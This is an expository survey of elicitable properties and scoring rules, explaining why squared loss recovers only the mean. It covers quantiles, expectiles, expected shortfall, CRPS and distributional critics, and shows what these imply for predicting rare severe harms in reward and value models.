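# Elicitable properties and scoring rules: what a training loss can recover, and what squared error implies for probabilities of rare harmful events

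## Losses, reports and what it means to recover a property

In statistics and decision theory, a feature of an uncertain outcome is elicitable if there is a scoring formula whose expected score is best only when the forecaster, who may be a person or a trained model, reports that feature's true value. The mean is one such feature. Meteorologists devised the first of these formulas to grade weather forecasts, and economists and finance researchers later adopted them. Frongillo and Waggoner point out in their 2024 survey, *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, that the rules for scoring forecasters and the loss functions for training models are the same mathematical object.

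### The set-up

A model receives a context, such as this morning's pressure and humidity readings, and issues a report, usually a number. An outcome then occurs. A loss, or scoring function, turns the report and the outcome into a number, and lower is better. Squared loss, for example, is the squared difference between the report and the outcome. If rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, a model that reports a 70% chance of rain has a loss of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss over many past cases.

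A distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome. For a September day in some town, it might be 30% for wet and 70% for dry. A conditional distribution does the same for cases that share a context. After a morning of falling pressure, for example, the chance of rain might be 80%. The training data record only whether each day was wet or dry, so the model has to estimate that probability from these outcomes.

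The expected loss of a report is its average loss over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. We write p for the true probability of an event and r for the reported one. If p = 0.3 for rain, a report of r = 0.3 has expected squared loss 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, a report of 0.5 has 0.25, and a report of 0 has 0.30. Even reporting the true probability leaves some expected loss, because no report can remove the uncertainty in the weather. Regret, the expected loss of a report minus the expected loss of the true value, is therefore often more useful. It is 0.04 for a report of 0.5 and 0.09 for a report of 0.

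### Properties and the losses that recover them

A property, also called a functional, is a rule that assigns a value to each distribution. Examples are the mean, the median, the variance and the probability of an event such as rain. A few very long hospital stays can pull the mean length of stay far above the median, so the answer to how long a patient will stay depends on which of the two is meant.

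Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out the definitions that most later authors use. A loss L is consistent for a property if, for every distribution under consideration, the true value t of the property has an expected loss no higher than that of any other report x:

E[L(t, Y)] ≤ E[L(x, Y)]

Y stands for the uncertain outcome and E for the average over its distribution. The loss is strictly consistent if the two sides are equal only when x is also a true value of the property. (There can be more than one true value, since some distributions have several medians.) Strictness matters because a constant loss is consistent for every property but can't recover any of them. Absolute error, the distance between report and outcome, is the usual consistent loss for the median.

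A property is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent loss exists for it. Mean rainfall is elicitable, but the variance of rainfall is not. Strict consistency and elicitability are both defined relative to a class of distributions. For example, squared loss is strictly consistent for the mean among distributions with finite variance. If the variance is infinite, every report has infinite expected squared loss, so the true mean scores no better than any other number.

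Gneiting uses a simulation to show what happens when nobody has fixed the property in advance. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price one day ahead, for 100,000 days. The price is the square of a normally distributed variable with mean zero and variance σ², where σ² changes daily. The statistician knows σ² and reports this true conditional mean of the price. The optimist always reports 5 and the pessimist always reports 0.05.

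| Loss | Statistician | Optimist | Pessimist | Report with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 | σ² (the mean) |
| Absolute error | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 | 0.455σ² (the median) |
| Absolute error divided by the outcome | 258,000 | 1,396,000 | 14,000 | as close to zero as possible |
| Absolute error divided by the report | 0.97 | 0.87 | 19.24 | 2.366σ² |

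The statistician comes first only under squared error, because she reported means and each of the other losses is lowest at some other number. Ziegel (2025) tells her students in *Point predictions and elicitability* that a request for the "best" prediction is therefore usually not a well-defined task. Her own run of the simulation reproduces the original ranking of the three forecasters under each loss. Gneiting's remedy is to tell the forecaster the loss beforehand, or to name the property and score the forecast with a loss that is consistent for it.

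So far the report has been a single number. A forecaster can also report a whole distribution, such as a probability for each possible amount of rain. A loss for such reports is called a scoring rule. It is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. Any consistent loss yields a proper scoring rule when we compute the relevant property of the reported distribution and apply the loss to it. For example, we can apply squared loss to the mean of the reported distribution. This rule is not strictly proper, because two very different rainfall distributions with the same mean always receive the same loss.

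This difficulty disappears for a yes-or-no event, because one probability fixes the whole distribution. Squared loss is then a strictly proper scoring rule, which forecasters call the Brier score. Log loss is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a 70% forecast of rain has a loss of about 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't.

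Calibration is a separate idea that concerns many reports together. If a doctor is calibrated, about 10% of the patients to whom she gives a 10% risk of relapse will relapse. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 forecasts that were not calibrated. Rain fell in only half of the cases where the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more. Calibration is not enough to make a forecast good. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

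Predictions of means or quantiles can also be calibrated. In *The Scope of Multicalibration*, Noarov and Roth study a stricter requirement, calibration within many groups of cases as well as overall. They prove that, under mild conditions, predictions of a continuous property can meet this requirement exactly when the property is elicitable.

### Harmful events and severity of harm

Ziegel opens her lectures with a Swiss forecast of 19.5°C and a 3% chance of rain for the village of Anzère. The 3% is a probability, but it is unclear from the forecast whether the 19.5°C is a mean, a median or something else.

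People often confuse two kinds of target when they talk about harm. One is a yes-or-no event, such as whether a patient has a stroke within a year. If the event counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the mean of the outcome is the probability of the event, so a loss that recovers means also recovers probabilities. The other target is a severity, such as the number of days a patient loses to illness. Its mean is an average amount of harm, not a probability.

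Suppose one drug makes every patient lose exactly one day, while another makes one patient in a thousand lose 1,000 days and the rest lose none. The mean severity is one day for both drugs, so the ideal report under squared loss is also the same. A regulator who cares about disasters would instead want the exceedance probability, the probability that severity is above a fixed level. For a level of 100 days, it is zero for the first drug and 0.001 for the second. Squared loss can recover this probability too, but only if the outcome is first recoded as a yes-or-no event, "more than 100 days lost". Scores from automated systems can be ambiguous in the same way. A severity of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 could mean a certain but trivial harm or a one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximal harm.

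### History

Border's *Convexity and incentive design* traces weather forecasts with rough probabilities to W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1905. E. B. Garriott, an American critic, replied that "our public insist upon having our forecasts expressed concisely and in unequivocal terms".

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried instead that forecasters, who often find the scoring system easier to analyse than the weather, might announce something other than what they expect in order to score better. He proposed his squared score in 1950 to prevent this. Most authors credit him with the first strictly proper scoring rule, though Border finds his argument hard to follow and is more comfortable crediting the statistician I. J. Good, who introduced the logarithmic rule in a 1952 paper.

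In 1956, the computer scientist John McCarthy stated without proof that all strictly proper scoring rules correspond to strictly convex functions. Hendrickson and Buehler published a full proof in 1971. In a 1981 letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals the probabilities he believes. He added that Gleason had found an error in the case of two kinds of weather, but that by then he had lost interest and never understood exactly what was at issue.

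Also in 1971, L. J. Savage worked out the form a loss must have to be consistent for the mean. Kent Osband's unpublished 1985 thesis moved from probabilities and means to properties in general. His interest was economic, and *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) considers a planner who wants an honest forecast of a mean from an agent of unknown expertise. The planner cannot check how precise the agent's forecast is or what that precision cost.

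Murphy and Daan introduced the term "consistent" in 1985, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced "elicitable" in 2008. Gneiting brought the two ideas together in the paper already mentioned, published in a journal in 2011. He also counted the losses researchers used in practice and found that 58 of the 63 forecasting papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* used squared error.

### The ideal minimiser and the trained model

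Brier, McCarthy and Osband all had in mind a person who holds a belief, or can form one, and needs a reason to state it. A model at the start of training has no belief to reveal. The theory identifies the report that would have the lowest expected loss if the true distribution were known. Given that distribution, the best report depends only on the loss, but a trained model's actual report also depends on other factors.

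As Frongillo and Waggoner explain, most training methods pick, from some class of functions, the one with the lowest total loss on a data set. Least-squares regression, for instance, picks among linear functions. Minimizing squared loss gives the conditional mean for each context only if the class contains a function that gives those means, and only in the limit of infinite data.

A small example in Brier's paper illustrates both conditions. It rained on three of ten days. A forecaster who must give the same probability of rain every day gets the best (lowest) score, 0.42, by saying 0.3. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice the modern ones.) The constant forecaster is like a model whose class contains only constants. Its best report is 0.3 on all ten days, even if the true chance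 was 0.8 on some of them and close to zero on others.

The same ten days show the effect of limited data. Suppose the chance of rain was really 0.2 every day. A constant report of 0.2 would have scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.42 for a constant report of 0.3, so a model trained on these days would wrongly settle on 0.3. The loss is strictly proper and the class contains the right answer, so the error comes from having too few days of data.

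Large neural networks can represent far more than a constant, which eases the first problem but doesn't remove the second. Their training also proceeds in small steps and stops where the loss is low, though not necessarily at its lowest. The remaining error then depends partly on how much the loss changes when a report is wrong.

Squared loss penalises small absolute errors in probability very lightly, even when the event is a serious harm. Reporting zero for a harmful event whose true probability is 0.001 incurs a regret of one millionth, while reporting 0.6 for an event whose probability is 0.5 incurs a regret of 0.01, ten thousand times as large. Yet most people would find the first error far more alarming, because it treats a possible disaster as impossible. The ideal minimiser makes neither error, but a trained model may make both, and its training will have put much more pressure on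 correcting the second. An open question is whether training on squared error limits how far anyone can trust a system's reported probabilities of rare harm.

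## Why squared error recovers the mean and nothing more

Squared loss pushes a model towards the mean of the number it is learning to predict. There is a short proof of this, which also shows that no other feature of the outcome's distribution affects the best report.

### The derivation

Let Y be the outcome in some fixed context, m its mean and x the model's report. The error splits into two parts:

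Y − x = (Y − m) + (m − x)

Squaring both sides gives

(Y − x)² = (Y − m)² + 2(m − x)(Y − m) + (m − x)²

Now take the average over the distribution of Y. The first term becomes the variance of Y. In the second term, m − x is a fixed number and Y − m averages to zero, so the term vanishes. The third term is a fixed number already. This leaves

E[(Y − x)²] = Var(Y) + (x − m)²

The report doesn't affect the variance, so the expected loss is lowest only at x = m. The regret of any other report is its squared distance from the mean. In the earlier rain example, the loss of 0.21 that remained even for a true report was the variance, 0.3 × 0.7. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, does the same calculation for outcomes with several numbers, and the regret is again the squared distance from the mean.

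Over many contexts, the regret is the average squared distance between the predictions and the conditional means. If a model class, such as straight lines, can't match all of these means, the function in the class that is closest to them by this measure has the lowest expected loss.

The regret depends on the distribution of Y only through its mean m, so every report has the same regret under any two distributions with the same mean. The spread of Y only changes how much loss remains after training. An engineer who sees a high remaining loss may infer that the outcomes are noisy, but the model's report doesn't contain that information.

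### The other losses that recover the mean

Squared loss belongs to a larger family, the Bregman losses. Each of them comes from a convex function φ, which is a curve that never bends downwards:

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

This is the height of the curve above its tangent at the report x, measured at the outcome y. Setting φ(t) = t² gives squared loss. For yes-or-no events, φ(t) = t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t) gives log loss.

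Averaging over Y shows that the regret of a report x is φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x), which is the loss if the outcome were m. The regret is zero at x = m and, if φ is strictly convex (its curve has no straight stretches), positive everywhere else. So these losses also recover the mean, and the rest of the distribution again does not affect the regret.

Savage's theorem of 1971 establishes that there are no others, under some regularity conditions. In Gneiting's statement of it, the outcomes lie in an interval and the loss has to meet three conditions:

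- it is never negative, and it is zero when the report equals the outcome;
- it is continuous in the report;
- its derivative with respect to the report exists and is continuous wherever the report differs from the outcome.

For distributions confined to a bounded part of the interval, such a loss is consistent for the mean if and only if it has the Bregman form.

Osband's short argument explains why. Suppose the outcome is a with probability q and b otherwise, let x be the mean, and let S′(x, y) be the slope of the loss with respect to the report x when the outcome is y. The expected loss must be flat at its minimum, so q S′(x, a) + (1 − q) S′(x, b) = 0. By the definition of the mean, q(x − a) + (1 − q)(x − b) = 0. Together these imply that S′(x, a)/(x − a) equals S′(x, b)/(x − b). Since a and b were arbitrary, this ratio depends only on the report, so we can call it h(x). The slope is therefore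 h(x)(x − y), and integrating it gives the Bregman formula, with h as the second derivative of φ.

The function h sets how heavily the loss penalizes errors around each value, and for squared loss it is constant. Savage also showed that squared loss is, up to a constant factor, the only Bregman loss that depends solely on the difference between report and outcome.

The choice of φ matters when reports are imperfect. Suppose the true mean of a positive quantity is 1, one forecaster reports 2 and another 0.5. Their regrets under squared loss are 1 and 0.25, so the second forecaster does better. With φ(t) = −log t, which econometricians use for volatility, the regrets are about 0.19 and 0.31, so the first does better. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, stress that real forecasts are rarely ideal, so their ranking can depend on which of these losses the evaluator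 picks.

When the variance is infinite, the expected squared loss is infinite for every forecast x, so it can't single out the mean. Brehmer shows that dropping the φ(y) term, which doesn't depend on x, solves this. For φ(t) = t², the loss becomes x² − 2xy, whose expected value is finite whenever the mean is. Its slope in x is the same as that of squared loss, so training takes the same steps.

### Two actions with the same mean

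Two actions can have the same mean harm, just as the two drugs do. Suppose action A always causes harm of severity 1, while action B causes harm of severity 1,000 with probability 0.001 and no harm otherwise. A model trained with squared loss to predict the severity of harm will, if it learns perfectly, predict 1 for both.

The expected loss that remains is the variance of the severity, which is 0 for A and 0.001 × 1,000² − 1² = 999 for B. But a user who sees only the two reports can't tell the actions apart. Anyone who uses the model to pick the least harmful action would even prefer B to a third action that always causes harm of severity 1.1. That may be the right choice for someone who cares only about total harm over many repetitions, but not for someone who wants to avoid disasters.

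We can distinguish A from B by recoding the target as an indicator that is 1 if the severity was above 100 and 0 if it was not. The indicator's mean is the probability of a severity above 100, so the model now outputs 0 for A and 0.001 for B. Using another Bregman loss on the original target would not help, since it would also recover a mean of 1.

| Target of the squared loss | Ideal report for A | Ideal report for B | Property recovered |
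|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1 | 1 | Mean severity |
| 1 if severity is above 100, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.001 | Exceedance probability for level 100 |
| 1 if there is any harm, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.001 | Probability of harm |
| Severity squared | 1 | 1,000 | Second moment |

The last row uses the mean of the squared outcome, or second moment. Frongillo and Kash use it in *On Elicitation Complexity* to obtain the variance. They apply squared loss to both the outcome and its square, so that the model outputs two means, and then subtract the square of the first mean from the second. This gives 1 − 1 = 0 for A and 1,000 − 1 = 999 for B. The method requires the squared outcome to have finite variance, a stronger condition than before.

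### Indicators at every level

A single indicator also misses some differences between actions. If the level is 100, an action that causes harm of severity 101 with probability 0.001 gets the same report as B. Using more levels recovers more of the distribution. Frongillo and Kash note that if there are only n possible outcomes, the probabilities of n − 1 of them determine the whole distribution. Squared loss on n − 1 indicators can therefore recover it in full.

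For an outcome that can be any number, we can use an indicator at every level u, equal to 1 if the outcome is at or below u. The report is then a whole curve F, where F(u) is the stated probability of an outcome at or below u. Adding up the squared errors over all levels gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(u) − 1{y ≤ u})² du

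The symbol 1{y ≤ u} stands for the indicator. The score is the Brier score applied at each level and integrated. The identity for squared loss therefore holds at each level too, as *Distributional regression with reject option* (2025) sets out. If G is the true curve, then

E[CRPS(F, Y)] = ∫ G(u)(1 − G(u)) du + ∫ (F(u) − G(u))² du

The first integral adds up the variances of the indicators, and the second is the regret. The regret is zero only if F and G agree, so the CRPS is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean.

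For action B, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.999. A forecast that treats B like A, predicting a severity of exactly 1 with certainty, scores 1.998, so the CRPS clearly separates the two actions. But a forecast of no harm at all scores 1.000, only 0.001 worse than the truth. The ideal forecast includes the rare disaster, but omitting it barely increases the loss, for the same reason that squared loss gives little weight to small errors near zero.

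In practice, researchers often use a finite set of levels. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) evaluates rainfall forecasts with ten intensity bins between 0 and 128 mm and multiplies each squared error by the width of its bin. For models that produce random samples instead of a curve, *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for weather models, computes the CRPS as the average distance between a sample and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two samples. The first term rewards accuracy, and subtracting the second rewards spread. If all samples are identical, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

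The CRPS is now commonly used as a training loss as well as to grade forecasts. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) lists several recent models of the atmosphere that use it. These models predict many quantities at once, and developers usually average the CRPS over them. This recovers the distribution of each quantity but not how the quantities vary together, so the predicted chance of extreme wind and extreme rain on the same day could still be wrong.

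Language models that predict numbers can use the same idea. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) has a model answer the same question several times and scores the answers together as one forecast distribution. Each answer's reward depends on how much worse the score would be without it. Scoring each answer on its own would push them all towards a single best number.

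### Value functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot controller learns by trial and error from rewards. Its return is the total reward it collects from a given moment on, often with later rewards discounted. Many methods train a second model, the critic, to predict the return from each situation. The usual loss is squared error, so the ideal critic outputs the expected return.

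In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider language models that learn to solve mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and no discounting. The expected return from a half-written solution is then the probability that the model will complete it correctly. Because the return can only be 0 or 1, its mean determines its whole distribution.

Trained critics are far from this ideal. To check them, Wang and colleagues had the model finish partial solutions many times and counted the successes. In one solution, a false step cut the estimated chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's prediction rose by almost 4 points. During training, the share of changes whose direction the critic predicted correctly fell from 50% to 46%, no better than chance. With the language model held fixed, log loss gave an accuracy of 50.7%, only slightly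 above the 50.5% for squared error. A critic that builds up its prediction step by step reached 52.7%.

*Start Classifying* (2026) also finds poor calibration. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a critic trained on squared error assigned an average success probability of about 60% to attempts that failed. The paper proposes a critic that assigns probabilities to 101 possible values of the return and predicts the mean of that distribution. Its Brier score was 19% better, with the largest improvement where success was unlikely. The language model's average accuracy also rose, from 15.9% to 18.7%.

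A simpler critic trained with log loss on success or failure did not raise average accuracy, but it raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 38% to 46%. This suggests that the choice of loss matters for rare successes. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that log loss can lead to better decisions than squared loss in simple linear settings. The same report is ideal for both losses, so any difference must come from how well the critic approximates it.

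Two common variations also rely on means. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes how critics often learn from targets that include their own predictions for later steps. The ideal report is then the mean of those targets, which equals the expected return only if the later predictions are right. Methods such as GRPO and RLOO drop the critic and compare each answer's reward with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question.

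### Reward and harm scores

Developers also train models to score a language model's responses for quality or harm. If the training data are numerical ratings, squared loss recovers the mean rating. Suppose half of the raters give a response 0 for harm and the other half give it 10. The score that minimizes squared loss is 5, the same as for a response that everybody rates 5. Raters often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

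Many score models learn from comparisons instead. People choose the better or less harmful of two responses, and the model learns scores whose difference predicts that choice. These scores are not mean severities, so the derivation above doesn't apply to them, but the model still reduces each response to one number.

Safe RLHF, a method for training language models on human feedback, learns a harm score from comparisons and limits the average score over all responses. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that a limit on the average still allows rare, severe outputs. They compare the whole distribution of scores with that of a reference model and push the trained model towards lower harm at every quantile. In their experiments, this made responses less harmful than Safe RLHF did, with similar helpfulness. But the distribution is over responses, and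 each response still has a single score. A response that is harmless for most users and disastrous for a few may therefore get the same score as one that is mildly harmful for everyone.

A score model can avoid this by predicting a distribution of scores for each response. Earlier designs output a mean and a variance, probabilities for a set of bins, or a grid of quantiles. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* generates many possible scores for the same response, and a user can compute a mean, a variance or a cautious lower estimate from them. It can represent raters who split into two camps, which a single mean and variance can't.

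### What a mean hides, and distributional value learning

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, study simulated robots that should complete a task while keeping their safety cost within a budget of 25 per episode. Standard methods apply this budget to the mean. If 90 out of 100 episodes have a safety cost of zero and the other ten have a safety cost of 100, the mean is 10, which is within the budget, even though one episode in ten exceeds it fourfold. In one of their navigation experiments, a method called CPO had a mean safety cost of 19, but the mean over its worst tenth of episodes was 139.

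Distributional value learning addresses this by training the critic to predict the whole distribution of the return, an approach Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued for in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary critics are trained using the fact that the expected return equals the expected next reward plus the discounted expected return from the next state. The same relation holds between the distributions, so a critic can learn them step by step too. If harm counts as a negative reward, such a critic can distinguish action A from action B.

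Researchers have recently brought this approach to language models. *DVPO* (2025) uses a critic with several output layers that each predict a grid of quantiles, and averages their predictions to reduce noise. *DFPO* (2026) also keeps the quantiles when it works out how much each step contributed to the result. The critic in *Start Classifying*, by contrast, passes only the mean of its distribution on to the language model's training. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, an ideal distributional critic provides no more information than an ideal ordinary one, so any advantage must come from easier training. A distributional critic can provide more information when rewards or harms come in degrees.

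Predicting the distribution of costs doesn't guarantee safer behaviour. Tetteh and Fleming replaced the ordinary cost critic with one that predicts 32 quantiles and penalised actions with high predicted costs in the worst cases. In two navigation tasks, the robots stopped making progress as the penalty grew, and the costs of their worst episodes still far exceeded the budget. In two simulated running and hopping tasks, a quantile critic kept the worst episodes within budget, but so did a method that used only mean costs. The results probably differed because safe and successful episodes were common in the running and hopping tasks and rare in the navigation tasks.

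*Beyond Expected Value* (2026) reports a similar limit in a simulation of conservation planning. A distributional critic improved species protection even though the planner still aimed for the best average result. Adding an explicit penalty for bad outcomes brought no further benefit, because outcomes varied too little for the penalty to matter.

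## Quantiles, variance and worst cases: which properties have a loss and which have none

Squared loss gives the same ideal report for action A (certain harm of severity 1) and action B (a one-in-a-thousand chance of severity 1,000). Someone who fears disasters needs a property that depends more on the bad outcomes. A quantile is one such property, and it has a loss. Expected shortfall has a loss only if the model reports a second number with it. Under mild conditions, no loss can recover the largest possible harm from any finite list of reports.

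### Quantiles and the pinball loss

A quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with a stated probability. If the 99% quantile of a river's yearly peak is 6 metres, the peak stays at or below 6 metres in 99 years out of 100. Banks call a quantile of their losses the value at risk. An exceedance probability is instead the probability that the outcome goes above a stated level.

The usual loss for a quantile is the pinball loss. For the quantile with probability α, a report x and an outcome y, it is

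S(x, y) = α(y − x) if y > x, and (1 − α)(x − y) if y ≤ x

With α = 0.99, the loss for reporting one unit too low is 99 times the loss for reporting one unit too high. With α = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction, and minimizing its expected value gives the median.

To find the best report, suppose the model raises x by a tiny amount d. Let F(x) be the probability that the outcome is at or below x. With that probability the loss grows by (1 − α)d, and otherwise it shrinks by αd. The expected loss therefore changes by

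(1 − α)F(x)d − α(1 − F(x))d = (F(x) − α)d

Raising the report x lowers the expected loss while F(x) is below α and increases it once F(x) is above α. The best report is therefore the point where F reaches α, which is the α-quantile.

For action B, F(x) is 0.999 for every x from 0 up to 1,000. The 99% quantile is therefore 0, because 0.999 is more than 0.99, and the 99.95% quantile is 1,000, because 0.999 is less than 0.9995. At the 99.95% level, a report of 0 has an expected pinball loss of 0.9995 and a report of 1,000 has 0.4995. At exactly 99.9%, every report between 0 and 1,000 has the same expected loss, and each is a valid quantile. Every quantile of action A is 1, so someone who compares the 99% quantiles will prefer B, and someone who compares the 99.95% quantiles will prefer A.

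A quantile also does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. An action that causes harm of 1,000 with probability 0.0008 and harm of a million with probability 0.0002 has the same 99% and 99.95% quantiles as B.

Quantiles, like the mean, have a family of suitable losses. Gneiting credits Thomson and Saerens with the general form, which replaces x and y in the pinball loss with g(x) and g(y) for an increasing function g. If g is bounded, the expected loss is always finite, so quantiles have a strictly consistent loss even for harms so heavy-tailed that their mean is infinite.

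### Expectiles

Newey and Powell introduced a relative of the quantile, the expectile, in 1987. Its loss is the squared error multiplied by τ if the outcome is above the report and by 1 − τ if it is below. The mean is the case τ = 0.5. At the best report, τ times the average excess of the outcome over the report equals 1 − τ times the average shortfall. For action B and τ = 0.99 this gives

0.99 × 0.001 × (1,000 − x) = 0.01 × 0.999 × x

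so x is about 90. If B's disaster were ten times as severe, the expectile would be ten times as large, while the 99% quantile would still be 0.

Expectiles also appeal to finance researchers, who call a risk measure coherent if it meets four requirements, one of which is that the risk of a combination never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. Quantiles violate this requirement. One use of action B has a 99% quantile of 0, but eleven independent uses cause at least one disaster with probability 0.011, so their total harm has a 99% quantile of 1,000. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, proves that the only elicitable coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution are certain expectiles, including the mean. Expectiles are hard to explain, though, because a reader can't infer from an expectile of 90 how likely the harm is to exceed 90, as they could from a 99% quantile.

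### Osband's condition

Osband's thesis contains a test for elicitability that many properties fail. If two distributions share a value of an elicitable property, every mixture of them must have that value too. A mixture arises when, for example, a coin toss decides which of the two distributions the outcome is drawn from.

For the proof, let L be a strictly consistent loss for the property, and let both distributions have the value t. Suppose the outcome comes from the second distribution with probability λ and from the first otherwise. The expected loss of a report x is then

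(1 − λ)E₀[L(x, Y)] + λE₁[L(x, Y)]

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the first and second distribution. Both terms are lowest at x = t and nowhere else, so their sum is too. Since L is strictly consistent, t must be the mixture's true value. Put less formally, t is the best report whichever way the coin lands, so it is also the best report before the toss.

The variance fails the test, because an outcome certain to be 0 and an outcome certain to be 1 both have variance 0, but their even mixture has variance 1/4.

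Expected shortfall, the average outcome in a stated worst share of cases, such as the worst 1%, also fails. In the worst 1% of cases for action B, a tenth have severity 1,000 and the rest cause no harm, so the expected shortfall is 100. An action that always causes harm of 100 has the same expected shortfall. An even mixture of the two has severity 1,000 with probability 0.0005 and 100 with probability 0.5. The worst 1% of cases in the mixture includes B's disasters but none of B's harmless outcomes, so the expected shortfall is (0.0005 × 1,000 + 0.0095 × 100) / 0.01 = 145.

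This result caused some concern in finance, because in 2012 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, was considering whether to replace value at risk with expected shortfall. Gneiting suggested that the lack of a loss might partly explain why few researchers had studied how to evaluate forecasts of expected shortfall. Ziegel extended the negative result to all spectral risk measures (weighted averages of expected shortfalls at different levels) except the mean.

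A property can pass this test and still not be elicitable. The mode, the value where the probability density is highest, passes because if two densities both peak at t, so does any mixture of them. Yet Heinrich proved in 2014 that the mode is not elicitable. The mode depends on the height of a peak, and a very tall peak can hold almost no probability. Adding such a peak moves the mode but hardly changes any expected loss. The nearest substitute is a loss that is 0 if the report is within a distance c of the outcome and 1 otherwise. It recovers the midpoint of the interval of width 2c that holds the most probability.

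### Joint reports

A model can still learn a property that isn't elicitable if it reports something else as well. For instance, the variance can be calculated from the mean and the mean square, as described above. The mean and variance are therefore elicitable as a pair, because they can be calculated from the mean and mean square, and vice versa.

Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, give a recipe that covers many more cases. It applies to any property that is itself the lowest achievable value of some expected loss. The variance is one, since it is the lowest expected squared error. Expected shortfall is another. To see this for the worst 1% of cases, choose a number v and define

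X = v + max(Y − v, 0) / 0.01

The mean of X is lowest when v is the 99% quantile of Y, and that minimum is the expected shortfall. For action B, this quantile is 0, so X is 100 times the severity and has mean 100, as before.

The model now reports both v and an estimate s of the expected shortfall. If s is positive, one loss that fits the recipe is

log s + X/s

If M is the mean of X, then for a given v the expected loss log s + M/s is lowest at s = M, where it equals log M + 1. The best v is therefore the one that minimizes M, which is the quantile. For action B, the correct pair (0, 100) has an expected loss of 5.61, compared with 5.91 for (0, 50) and 7.91 for (1,000, 1,000).

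Replacing X with the squared error (Y − x)² turns this into a loss for the mean x and the variance s. Apart from constants, it is the log loss of a normal distribution, but it also recovers the mean and variance of outcomes that aren't normal.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, gave the first general proof that a quantile and the expected shortfall beyond it are jointly elicitable. This refuted Frongillo and Kash's conjecture that joint reports help only when the pair can be recoded as properties that are each elicitable, as the mean and variance can. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, later extended the result from the average of the worst cases to other properties of them, such as their expectile, under an extra condition on the loss.

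A joint loss scores the quantile and the expected shortfall together, so a forecaster may rank first because of a better quantile rather than a better expected shortfall.

### Elicitation complexity

The elicitation complexity of a property is the smallest number of reported values that determine the property and together have a strictly consistent loss. It is 2 for the variance and for expected shortfall. For a list of k different quantiles, it is k if the class of distributions is rich enough. In machine learning, it counts a model's outputs, not its internal parameters.

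Some properties, such as the square of the mean, fail Osband's test but still have a complexity of 1. The squared mean fails because it is 1 when the outcome is certain to be −1 or certain to be 1, but 0 for an even mixture of the two. Its complexity is 1 because a model can report the mean and the user can square it.

Without some restriction on the reports, every property would have complexity 1, because a single real number has infinitely many digits and can in principle encode a whole distribution. Frongillo and Kash rule this out by requiring the reports to be identifiable, which means that the true values, and no others, satisfy an equation about averages. For the mean m, the equation is E[Y − m] = 0.

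A property's complexity depends on the choice of restriction. With n possible outcomes, the probability of the most likely one has complexity 2 under a slightly relaxed version of Frongillo and Kash's condition, but n − 1 under the older definition of Lambert, Pennock and Shoham, which requires each report to be elicitable by itself.

Complexity can also fall if the loss can use several outcomes from the same distribution. Half the squared difference between two independent outcomes has the variance as its mean, so squared loss on that quantity recovers the variance from a single report. This works for repeated laboratory measurements, but usually not for a patient who has an operation once.

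### The largest possible harm

Expected shortfall and the variance need only two reports. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, study properties for which the situation is much worse. They call a property T a max-functional if its value for a mixture is always the larger of the two original values:

T(λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₀) = max(T(F₀), T(F₁)) for every λ strictly between 0 and 1

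The largest possible outcome is a max-functional. If one action can cause harm of up to 10 and another up to 1,000, any mixture of the two can cause harm of up to 1,000, however rarely it involves the second action.

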